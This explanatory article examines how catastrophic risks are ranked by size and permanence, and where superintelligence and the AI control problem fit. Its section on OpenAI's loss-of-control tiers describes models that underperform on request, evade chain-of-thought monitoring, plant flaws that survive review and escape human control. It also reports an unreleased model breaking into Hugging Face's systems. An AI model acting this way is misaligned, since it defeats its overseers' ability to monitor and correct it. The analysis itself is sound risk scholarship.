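# How Catastrophic Risks Are Ranked by Scale, and Where the Control Problem for Superintelligence Fits

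## What is being ranked, and why superintelligence is on the list

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people all over the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and extreme climate change, and over the past three decades advanced artificial intelligence has joined them. Governments, scientists and companies rank these risks because nobody can work equally hard on all of them. The rankings are hard to check because few of these disasters have ever happened and the worst could happen only once.

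Superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all areas of thought that matter, is the most disputed entry. It is listed because of an argument that people could lose control of such a system, whereas the case for listing nuclear war starts from warheads that inspectors can count.

### Hazards, risks and catastrophes

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a war, a virus or an AI system. How much risk it carries depends partly on what it strikes. Specialists in disaster reduction write this as Hazard × Vulnerability = Risk. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review prepared for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, describes how researchers have applied the formula to global catastrophes. Whether an asteroid on course for the Earth causes a global catastrophe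 depends on whether anyone can deflect it, how far the dust spreads, and whether food production fails under the darkened sky. More surprisingly, work on volcanoes has found that an eruption well short of the largest kind could do damage worldwide if it happened beside a cluster of shipping lanes and submarine cables. Ranking hazards by their physical violence would therefore put them in the wrong order.

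Risk also involves probability. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced the term "existential risk", the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses probability to mean the best subjective estimate available at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared beforehand might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide did not know that. A hazard can therefore belong on a list of risks until new knowledge rules it out.

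Proposed thresholds for a global catastrophe differ widely. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), wrote of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" and suggested that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses would qualify. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit, proposed a much higher threshold, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people today. Sundaram and Mani call both numbers arbitrary, though the second has become common shorthand. The choice of threshold affects which events count. Covid-19, with perhaps 20 million deaths on the high estimates, meets the first but falls far short of the second. Even the 1918 influenza killed only about 5.4 percent of the people then alive, on the highest estimate.

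Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk is one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reworded this in 2013 to specify that the extinction is premature and that the lost potential is for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened it to a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long term potential". In all three versions, the loss must be permanent. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A similar regime that nobody could ever remove would be existential, even if most people lived through it.

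Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risks, though a permanent worldwide tyranny that killed few people would be existential and still miss the one-tenth threshold. Usage also varies, even within a single paper. Sundaram and Mani describe existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks in their introduction, but their working definition of global catastrophic risks covers only events from which society can recover. When comparing two published rankings, it helps to check which convention each follows before comparing their numbers.

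### How the list grew

The idea that humanity could die out from natural causes is recent. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts that most scientists rejected the idea that any species could go extinct until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier identified bones from Siberia and North America as those of mammoths and mastodons. Poets and novelists were early to imagine human extinction. Lord Byron reportedly mused about men using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet, and in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) a plague empties the world. The first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines that Beard and Torres record is Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin Amongst the Machines", which came some eighty years before the atomic bomb.

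The atomic bomb made the subject a scientific one. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later it introduced its Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared that radioactive particles would spread far beyond the targets and kill most people slowly.

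In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs, which gave planetary disaster a geological precedent. In 1983 a group including Richard Turco and Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill the planet, an effect they called nuclear winter. Nuclear war had been on the list for decades, but people's main fear now shifted from fallout to cold and famine, which gave more countries far from any target reason to worry.

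By the mid-1990s the list of catastrophic risks had become long and rather strange. In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) listed nuclear war, gene-spliced diseases spread by aerosol, ozone loss, greenhouse warming, comets, runaway nanotechnology and accidents in particle physics. He also worried about computers, partly because they controlled nuclear weapons and vital information systems, and partly because people in the AI field expected machines to overtake humans within a century. His book of the same year, *The End of the World*, has a fuller catalog, reproduced in the Times Higher Education review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). "Disasters connected with computers" is fourth among the man-made dangers that Leslie thought people often failed to recognize. In *The end is nigh*, he put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 5 percent based on the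 hazards themselves. He then raised it to 40 percent because of the "doomsday argument", which reasons from our position in the sequence of all humans ever born and adds no information about any particular hazard.

Bostrom's 2002 paper turned the catalog into something like a ranking by listing the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct in rough order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, and an engineered pathogen fifth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a set of firm assertions, and two of the top three would now strike most readers as odd. The astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to a wide public with *Our Final Century* (2003), and the 2008 volume by Bostrom and Ćirković gathered specialists on the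 separate hazards. Ord's own estimates, published in 2020, put AI first.

Governments have since written lists as well. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden, severe changes to the climate. It includes AI only under a general heading for emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani point out that the criteria for selection are unclear, and much the same is true of the older lists. Hazards were added to those because someone could describe a plausible way for them to cause global ruin, which is a poor basis for ranking them, though a reasonable one for starting a list.

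### What superintelligence adds

Many harms from AI don't involve superintelligence. Ord mentions entrenched discrimination, mass unemployment and oppressive surveillance in a passage reprinted in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, but sets them aside. He thinks the most plausible existential risk would come from AI researchers succeeding in their ambition to build agents whose general intelligence surpasses our own.

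The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, gives several reasons to expect machines to go past the human level rather than settle near it. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can also sometimes increase a machine's computing power tenfold by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a favorable example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it shows that progress need not stall when a machine reaches the human level.

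In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) cautions against speaking of an AI system's "level" of intelligence. Search engines excel at memory and chess programs at planning, but neither can do what the other does, so no single scale fits both. There will be no single moment when AI overtakes humans, because systems general enough to compare with people at all will already be far ahead of them in many respects. Superintelligence is therefore best understood as a range of capability that AI systems may reach unevenly, ability by ability.

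The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend and remains correctable. For Russell, it means keeping power permanently over entities "far more powerful than ourselves". He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the worry in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, saying that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Loss of control is the failure in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Russell explains that it might arise without malice or consciousness in the machine, because people specify objectives imperfectly and machines pursue them too well.

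The definitions also leave unclear whether it would be an existential catastrophe if AI replaced humanity. If machines replaced us and flourished, "Earth-originating intelligent life" would have survived, so on Bostrom's wording one could argue that no existential catastrophe had occurred. Leslie reported that several people working on AI thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced all of us. He answered that it was far from clear that computers would ever be conscious. Ord's definition refers to humanity, but the post *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that he does not mean to deny the value of other animals or of successors to our species. The usual approach, which is also the simplest, is to count human extinction as an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it.

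### The 2023 statement and its two claims

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with several hundred signatures. It calls for efforts to reduce the risk of "extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside work on other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a long letter so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign.

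The short sentence also combines two claims, one about size and one about priority. The first is that the possible harm from AI belongs in the same class as that from pandemics and nuclear war, and the second is that it deserves comparable effort. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes both claims explicitly. Its headline describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and further down the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, calls for "the same level of effort" that the world has put into avoiding nuclear war.

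The statement is nearly impossible to dispute on size because its wording assumes extinction, the largest possible death toll. It leaves open whether AI could cause that outcome. It also compares "extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, which are hazards that range from a limited outbreak or exchange to a global disaster. A fair comparison would set extinction from AI beside extinction from a pandemic or a nuclear war, or the whole range of AI disasters beside the whole range of the others.

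The public dispute has been about priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that extinction would be bad and that its probability might even be rising, but they argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They wrote that a pandemic was still under way, that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that climate change, which the statement leaves out, had very likely already begun to be catastrophic. They also expected people to cause any given kind of harm by misusing AI well before a rogue system could cause it. They argued that signatories who believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should be shutting down data centers, and that those who do not believe this should deal with present harms first.

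The dilemma overlooks that a danger some years away can be urgent now if the defenses take years to build. Hendrycks made this point when he recalled how few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19. The critics also relied on the view that runaway AI was "a way off yet", which the speed of progress since 2023 has weakened. Their complaint that present harms are neglected does not depend on that view, and it has persisted. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025) contains much the same position, that extreme risks are possible but limited resources should go to more pressing harms first. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the Center for AI Safety replied to the critics that extinction is one AI risk among several and that some remedies, such as making developers legally liable, address many of them at once. Such shared remedies reduce the competition for resources but cannot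 eliminate it.

Lazar and colleagues observed that the company heads who signed were also the people best placed to gain from rules written around future rogue systems, which is a fair reason to discount their signatures. That reason hardly applies to Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, or Angela Kane, formerly the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, who both signed and who know other catastrophic risks from their own work. Still, a signature shows that someone is concerned about extinction from AI, but not how likely they think it is. People who think it very unlikely but worth guarding against could sign alongside those who expect it, as MIRI does if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

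Later campaigners have made more specific demands. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Justifying such a prohibition takes more than agreement about the scale of the risk.

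Getting from the size of a harm to its priority involves five questions, which are easiest to follow in a fixed order. The first is how large the harm is, counting both the people it reaches and what it does to each of them. The second is how much of it anyone could later reverse. These two come first because they determine whether a hazard counts as a catastrophe at all, and whether its worst outcome is existential. The third is how probable that worst outcome is, as opposed to some milder form of the hazard. The fourth is by what mechanism the harm would come about. For superintelligence, any probability estimate depends heavily on this mechanism because there are no past cases to count. The fifth is what to compare the hazard with. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and a machine that ends the species are different kinds of entry, and comparing them requires first answering the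 other four questions about each in the same terms.

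## Setting a scale for the size of a harm

Anyone who ranks catastrophes by size has to choose a scale. Most people use deaths, which can be counted and which everybody agrees are bad. Legislators often include financial losses as well. Philosophers have tended to sort harms into named classes instead. The choice changes the order of the list. For example, a cyberattack that ruined a continent's banks but killed nobody would be near the top of a ranking by dollars lost and absent from a ranking by deaths.

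### Bostrom's grid

The best-known classes come from a grid with scope on one axis and severity on the other. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines scope as the size of the population at risk and severity as how badly the harm would affect that population. Probability would be a third axis. Bostrom put an example in every cell except the top right one, which he marked with an X for existential risk.

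| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | X |
| Trans-generational | One beetle species lost | Dark age | Aging |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
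| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

People barely notice an imperceptible harm. An endurable harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin anyone's quality of life. A crushing harm either kills people or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. The clearest examples are in the personal row: losing a hair, having a car stolen, and dying in a crash.

The local row covers harms to a region or a distinct group. Examples are the delay from one extra vehicle, which is too small to feel, a recession, which most people live through, and genocide. Genocide counts as local because the row records only how many people a harm reaches, and genocide strikes one group. Global harms reach all of humanity or a large part of it. Bostrom's examples are a hundredth of a degree of warming, a thinner ozone layer, and a world tyranny that eventually falls.

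The top two rows extend scope into the future. A trans-generational harm affects numerous generations. A dark age counts as endurable because life goes on in it, while aging counts as crushing because it kills everyone who doesn't die of something else first. A pan-generational harm affects all or almost all future generations. The loss of one Picasso painting and the loss of the whole cultural heritage are both permanent, but the first is trivial for each generation and the second is serious. The X marks harms that are both permanent and crushing. Some placements are debatable. For example, it is hard to see why the extinction of a beetle species sits a row below the loss of a painting, since both are irreversible. Bostrom also left room beyond the edges for "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity, but gave no examples.

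If two risks are equally probable, the one nearer the top right corner is more serious. This rule can't rank two risks when one is higher on scope and the other is higher on severity, which is the case for 30 of the 105 possible pairs of the grid's fifteen cells. For example, a dark age reaches more generations than a short-lived global tyranny, but the tyranny is worse for the people under it, and the grid doesn't specify how much scope makes up for how much severity. The cells are also wide. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred and another that killed nine in ten could both fall in the global and crushing cell, although any sensible ranking would put them far apart.

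### Whether to count people who do not exist yet

Counting deaths distinguishes the two pandemics, but it requires deciding whom to count. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent all future human history.

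The death toll can support either side, depending on whether it includes future people. Among people now alive, going from 99 to 100 percent adds about 80 million deaths to roughly eight billion, an increase of about 1 percent. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length could be lived. That is more than a million times the present population. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while the 99 percent war would prevent few of them if the survivors rebuilt.

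Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is a change of one in a hundred million, and multiplying that by 10<sup>16</sup> lives gives a hundred million lives saved. Bostrom also estimates 10<sup>52</sup> lives for a future in which minds run on computers across the accessible universe. With either figure, a hazard's rank depends almost entirely on its probability of causing an existential catastrophe, and hardly at all on whether it would otherwise kill a thousand people or a billion.

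For this arithmetic, Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. He describes this as a simplified version of one important class of ethical theories and does not try to settle whether it is right. People who think we owe much more to living people than to people who might exist in the future will reject the last assumption and rank risks quite differently. A ranking meant for both kinds of reader should therefore record deaths among living people and the loss of the future in separate columns, so that readers can see which of the two put a hazard at the top.

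### Cut-offs in research and government

Researchers have proposed thresholds for deaths among people now alive that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who grade hazards on a color scale, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at a billion deaths, about the same as the Global Challenges Foundation's tenth of humanity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "several million fatalities" or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of ten million deaths is much closer to Chin's.

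Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also place catastrophic risk at about a tenth of the world's population, but they count everyone a harm affects, not only those it kills. Their threshold is therefore much easier to reach. Their examples include AI-enabled surveillance that gives an authoritarian government control over hundreds of millions of people, which need not kill anyone, and the 1918 influenza, which killed well under a tenth of humanity. In the same passage, they also write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions" of people, and the low end of that range is more than a hundred times below their own threshold. Anyone who cites the ten percent figure should say whether it counts deaths or people affected.

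Governments set their cut-offs according to what they have to prepare for. The UK's National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies that the British government plans for, grades impact on five levels: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. For deaths, the first four bands are 1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200 and 201 to 1,000, and anything above 1,000 is catastrophic. The upper limit of each band is five times that of the band below, which is enough to separate a train crash from a severe flood. But a bad heatwave and human extinction would both fall in the top band. The scale is also a national one. A thousand deaths among Britain's 69 million people is the same share of the population as about 120,000 deaths worldwide.

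The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets no numerical threshold and defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which leaves out the permanent tyrannies and stagnations that Bostrom and Ord include. Because the first definition has no threshold, officials don't have to argue about whether 700 million deaths would qualify. However, two agencies could apply it to the same hazard and reach opposite conclusions, with no way to show which was wrong.

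### Cut-offs for AI

American states have set far lower thresholds for AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, regulate developers of the most advanced AI models. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of property damage.

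The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime if a person did it, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage. The definitions also exclude lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that anyone could have found in much the same form elsewhere.

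Fifty casualties is a reasonable cut-off for what the laws require. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and all developers of such models must report serious incidents. Penalties in California reach a million dollars per violation. If legislators had set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the duty to plan would have covered almost nothing that a regulator could recognize in advance. The threshold for incident reports is even lower than fifty, since Gluck notes that a loss of control that injures one person is already a "critical safety incident".

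The European Union does not use numbers to set the scale of a harm. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk", and a code of practice explains how. According to Chin, the code's four systemic risks are cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The traits that help identify a systemic risk include a significant impact, high speed, a tendency to cascade, and difficulty of reversal. These traits capture more than a death toll does, but they are harder to apply because a developer has to judge what "significant" means.

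Companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which AI abilities need special safeguards. The framework focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

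That definition may soon change. OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version appeared on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between early October and November 9. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still uses the 2025 version's categories and levels, so "thousands" remains the company's published figure.

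OpenAI gives a second threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and Europe. The document uses California's figures but misstates one of them as "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas the law also counts serious injuries. An accident that killed ten people and gravely injured sixty would meet the legal definition but fall short of OpenAI's figure. The practical effect is probably small, because OpenAI offers the number as one example of severe harm.

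### All the thresholds on one scale

These numbers are too far apart for an ordinary chart, but they fit on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step multiplies the number of people by ten. The right-hand column of the table gives each threshold as a power of ten, so 3 means a thousand people and 6 means a million.

| Threshold | People | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1.7 |
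| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | 3.0 |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | About 3.5 |
| Chin, "catastrophic risk" | Several million dead | About 6.5 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, global catastrophe | 10 million dead | 7.0 |
| Global Challenges Foundation, global catastrophe | About 800 million dead | 8.9 |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, global catastrophe | 1 billion dead | 9.0 |
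| Human extinction | About 8.2 billion dead | 9.9 |

Extinction is a little over eight steps from the state laws' cut-off, a factor of more than a hundred million. Every event in that range is "catastrophic" under at least one definition. Even without extinction, the lowest and highest cut-offs are more than seven steps apart. The American federal and European definitions can't be placed in the table, though the federal wording clearly belongs toward the bottom rows.

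The gap matters most when a probability is quoted without its threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that an event ten times as deadly is three times as rare. Getting from 50 deaths to 800 million takes 7.2 tenfold steps, so the larger event would be nearly 3,000 times less likely. A forecaster who gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the California sense would then be giving about 0.004 percent for one in the Global Challenges Foundation's sense. If a newspaper reported the forecast as "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe", a reader used to the literature on nuclear winter would overestimate the forecaster's probability of an event on that larger scale by a factor of thousands. The real relationship between size and rarity is uncertain for every hazard on the list. For AI, the probability could fall much more slowly as size increases, because an AI system able to kill a million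 people might also be able to kill everyone. This uncertainty makes it more important to ask for the threshold, because nobody can convert one probability into the other without knowing the relationship.

### What a casualty costs

Several of these thresholds can be met by either a number of people harmed or a dollar amount of damage. Dividing the dollars by the people gives the dollar value each threshold implies for one casualty. For SB 53, this is a billion dollars divided by 50, or $20 million. For OpenAI's severe harm, it is roughly $100 million if we pair $300 billion with 3,000 people. Bostrom and Ćirković's ten trillion dollars and ten million deaths give $1 million. The scoring rubric of a 2026 Delphi study, in which experts revised their estimates over several rounds, pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, which gives $100,000.

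The highest of these figures is a thousand times the lowest. For comparison, American regulators commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. SB 53's figure of $20 million is fairly close to this, although it also covers people who are seriously injured and recover. The Delphi rubric's figure is about a hundredth of the regulators' value.

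The ratio of dollars to casualties affects which part of a threshold a disaster reaches first, even though nobody who wrote these definitions set out to put a price on life. California's legislators, for example, may simply have wanted to cover a cyberattack that destroys property and injures no one. At $100 million per casualty, few disasters reach the monetary threshold first, but at $100,000 they often will. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. Its damage would put it above the million-death mark in the Delphi rubric, although its death toll was more than 500 times too small to reach that mark.

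A low price per casualty also makes disasters in rich countries rank higher, because buildings and businesses there are expensive. A famine in a poor country can kill hundreds of thousands of people and destroy very little that has a market price. If a survey's rubric offers both anchors for the same level, one expert may think of the deaths and another of the dollars, and the organizers will then average answers to different questions. The remedy is to ask about deaths and damage separately, or at least to set the anchors at a ratio the organizers would defend.

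### Why companies grade abilities instead

AI companies almost never estimate casualties when they rate a particular model. OpenAI uses harm mainly to decide which areas to watch. It closely tracks an area of ability if that ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The areas that currently meet these criteria are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI then measures what a model can do in these areas and rates it High or Critical if it is capable enough.

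There are good reasons to grade a model's abilities rather than the size of the harm it might cause. Most of the harms in question have never happened, so there are no records from which to estimate their size. The number of people a model might hurt also depends on who uses it, how well hospitals and networks are protected, and luck. A developer can't test any of these, but it can test the model's abilities before release, when there is still time to add safeguards. Grading abilities also picks up warnings that a casualty count would miss. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a breach would rank near the bottom of any table of deaths, yet Axios reports it as one of the events that preceded OpenAI's changes to its safety practices.

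In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI grades the control problem separately, dividing the abilities relevant to loss of control into three tiers.

A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but does not match human experts. It shows basic awareness of its situation when testers elicit it, and it deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. For example, it might do slightly worse on a test if someone told it to.

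A Tier 2 model is roughly as effective as a human expert on long and complex work, though with different strengths and weaknesses. It can also reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. OpenAI's examples include planting software flaws that survive an expert's review.

Tier 3 is for a model that surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects and works on its own for long periods. It is stealthy enough that people monitoring it cannot reliably detect an attempt to escape their control, or rule one out. Such a model could acquire resources and expand its capacity while people were trying to stop it.

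None of the tiers specifies how many people would be harmed. A Tier 2 model at work in a country's power stations might harm millions, while a Tier 3 model on a sealed computer might harm nobody. The top tier starts roughly where superintelligence begins, with a model that is better than leading experts at most complex work, and it has no upper limit. A system slightly better than those experts would therefore get the same grade as one that surpasses all of humanity together. Each tier also requires both skill and stealth, which may not develop together, so a brilliant model that made no effort to hide anything would fit none of the descriptions. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

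A grade can be linked to harm only indirectly, as with self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model as Critical in this area if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Reaching that threshold does not itself hurt anyone. The worry is that new abilities would then arrive faster than people could test and control them, and any harm would come through some other ability.

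The same label can also cover harms of different sizes. For biology, OpenAI bases the Critical level on the danger that people could create new agents capable of causing millions of deaths. For cybersecurity, it writes of "catastrophe" from attacks on military or industrial systems but gives no figure. OpenAI's estimates therefore don't show that the two Critical ratings represent equally large harms.

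OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated September 3, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it widely, with stronger protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement. These ratings describe what a model could do, and the expected harm depends on how well the protections work.

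How a company releases a model also affects how much harm it can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique from 2025, argues that biological and cyber misuse carries relatively low stakes when the model runs on the company's own servers. Small-scale misuse would probably come first, people would notice it, and the company could withdraw the model. If that is right, the same level of ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw it. The post also says the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra reached in 2026, sounds "extremely high".

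Some ratings also include a margin of caution. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, since users may find ways to get more out of the model than testers did. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards. In a ranking by size, however, two models with the same rating may differ a good deal. One may have clearly shown the ability, while OpenAI merely could not rule it out in the other.

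### Harms that deaths do not capture

A scale based on deaths leaves out people who survive but whose lives are ruined. Grey and Segerie describe several such outcomes. In one, AI systems do everything better than people do, and humans live in safety and comfort without any sense of purpose. In another, a future civilization creates vast numbers of artificial minds that can suffer, and treats them badly. The mildest version of the first might not be a catastrophe, and the second is possible only if such minds can be conscious. But a count of human deaths scores both as zero because of the unit it uses, without any assessment of how bad they would be.

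Slow harms also tend to go uncounted. Under the state laws, a catastrophe has to arise from a single incident. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In a gradual loss, people hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back, and there might never be an incident with fifty casualties. Indirect harms can be missed too, such as Chin's example of automation causing mass unemployment, which leads to political instability and the breakdown of society. Counting only direct deaths would miss nearly all of that damage.

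The harms that are hardest to count also have the least developed scales. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offense, for biological and similar threats, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort public opinion or undermine elections. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release probably suits the problem better than testing beforehand. These are fair reasons, but a ranking built from company ratings would leave manipulation out, and a reader could easily mistake the gap for a finding that the risk is small.

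One remedy is to convert every harm into a single unit, such as years of healthy life. This captures injury and illness but does little to measure lost freedom, and someone has to decide how many years of life a year under tyranny is worth. A clumsier option that hides less is to keep separate columns for deaths, serious injuries, economic damage, and a written description of what survivors could no longer do or decide. Bostrom's grid is still useful for that last column, because it puts a permanent world tyranny in the same cell as extinction and a short-lived one two rows lower, whatever their death tolls.

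## Judging whether a harm can be undone

A death toll measures how bad a disaster is at its worst, but not how long the damage lasts or whether anyone can repair it. The size of a disaster and its permanence depend on different facts. Epidemiologists can use the way a virus spreads to estimate how many people it would kill, but whether the survivors could rebuild depends on their seeds, tools, skills and politics. The remedies also differ, since a seed vault might help the survivors farm but wouldn't protect anyone from the virus. A ranking that combines size and permanence into one score hides these differences.

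### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from the second to the third mattered most, though it adds comparatively few deaths, so the comparison separates a harm's permanence from its size. He argued that civilization is only a few thousand years old and could last as much as a billion more, so everything up to now may be a tiny fraction of human history. He expected some people who care little about adding future happiness to agree with him, because extinction would also end science, art and moral progress.

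This judgment depends on whether the survivors of the 99 percent war could recover. If they could never rebuild, or if they died out within a century, the two wars would have much the same long-term outcome, and Parfit's reason for distinguishing them would mostly no longer apply.

Parfit also predicted that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on members of the British and American public, Oxford students, and people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and his colleagues changed Parfit's 99 percent to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then chose which gap was greater. The table shows how many of them agreed with Parfit.

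| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
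| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

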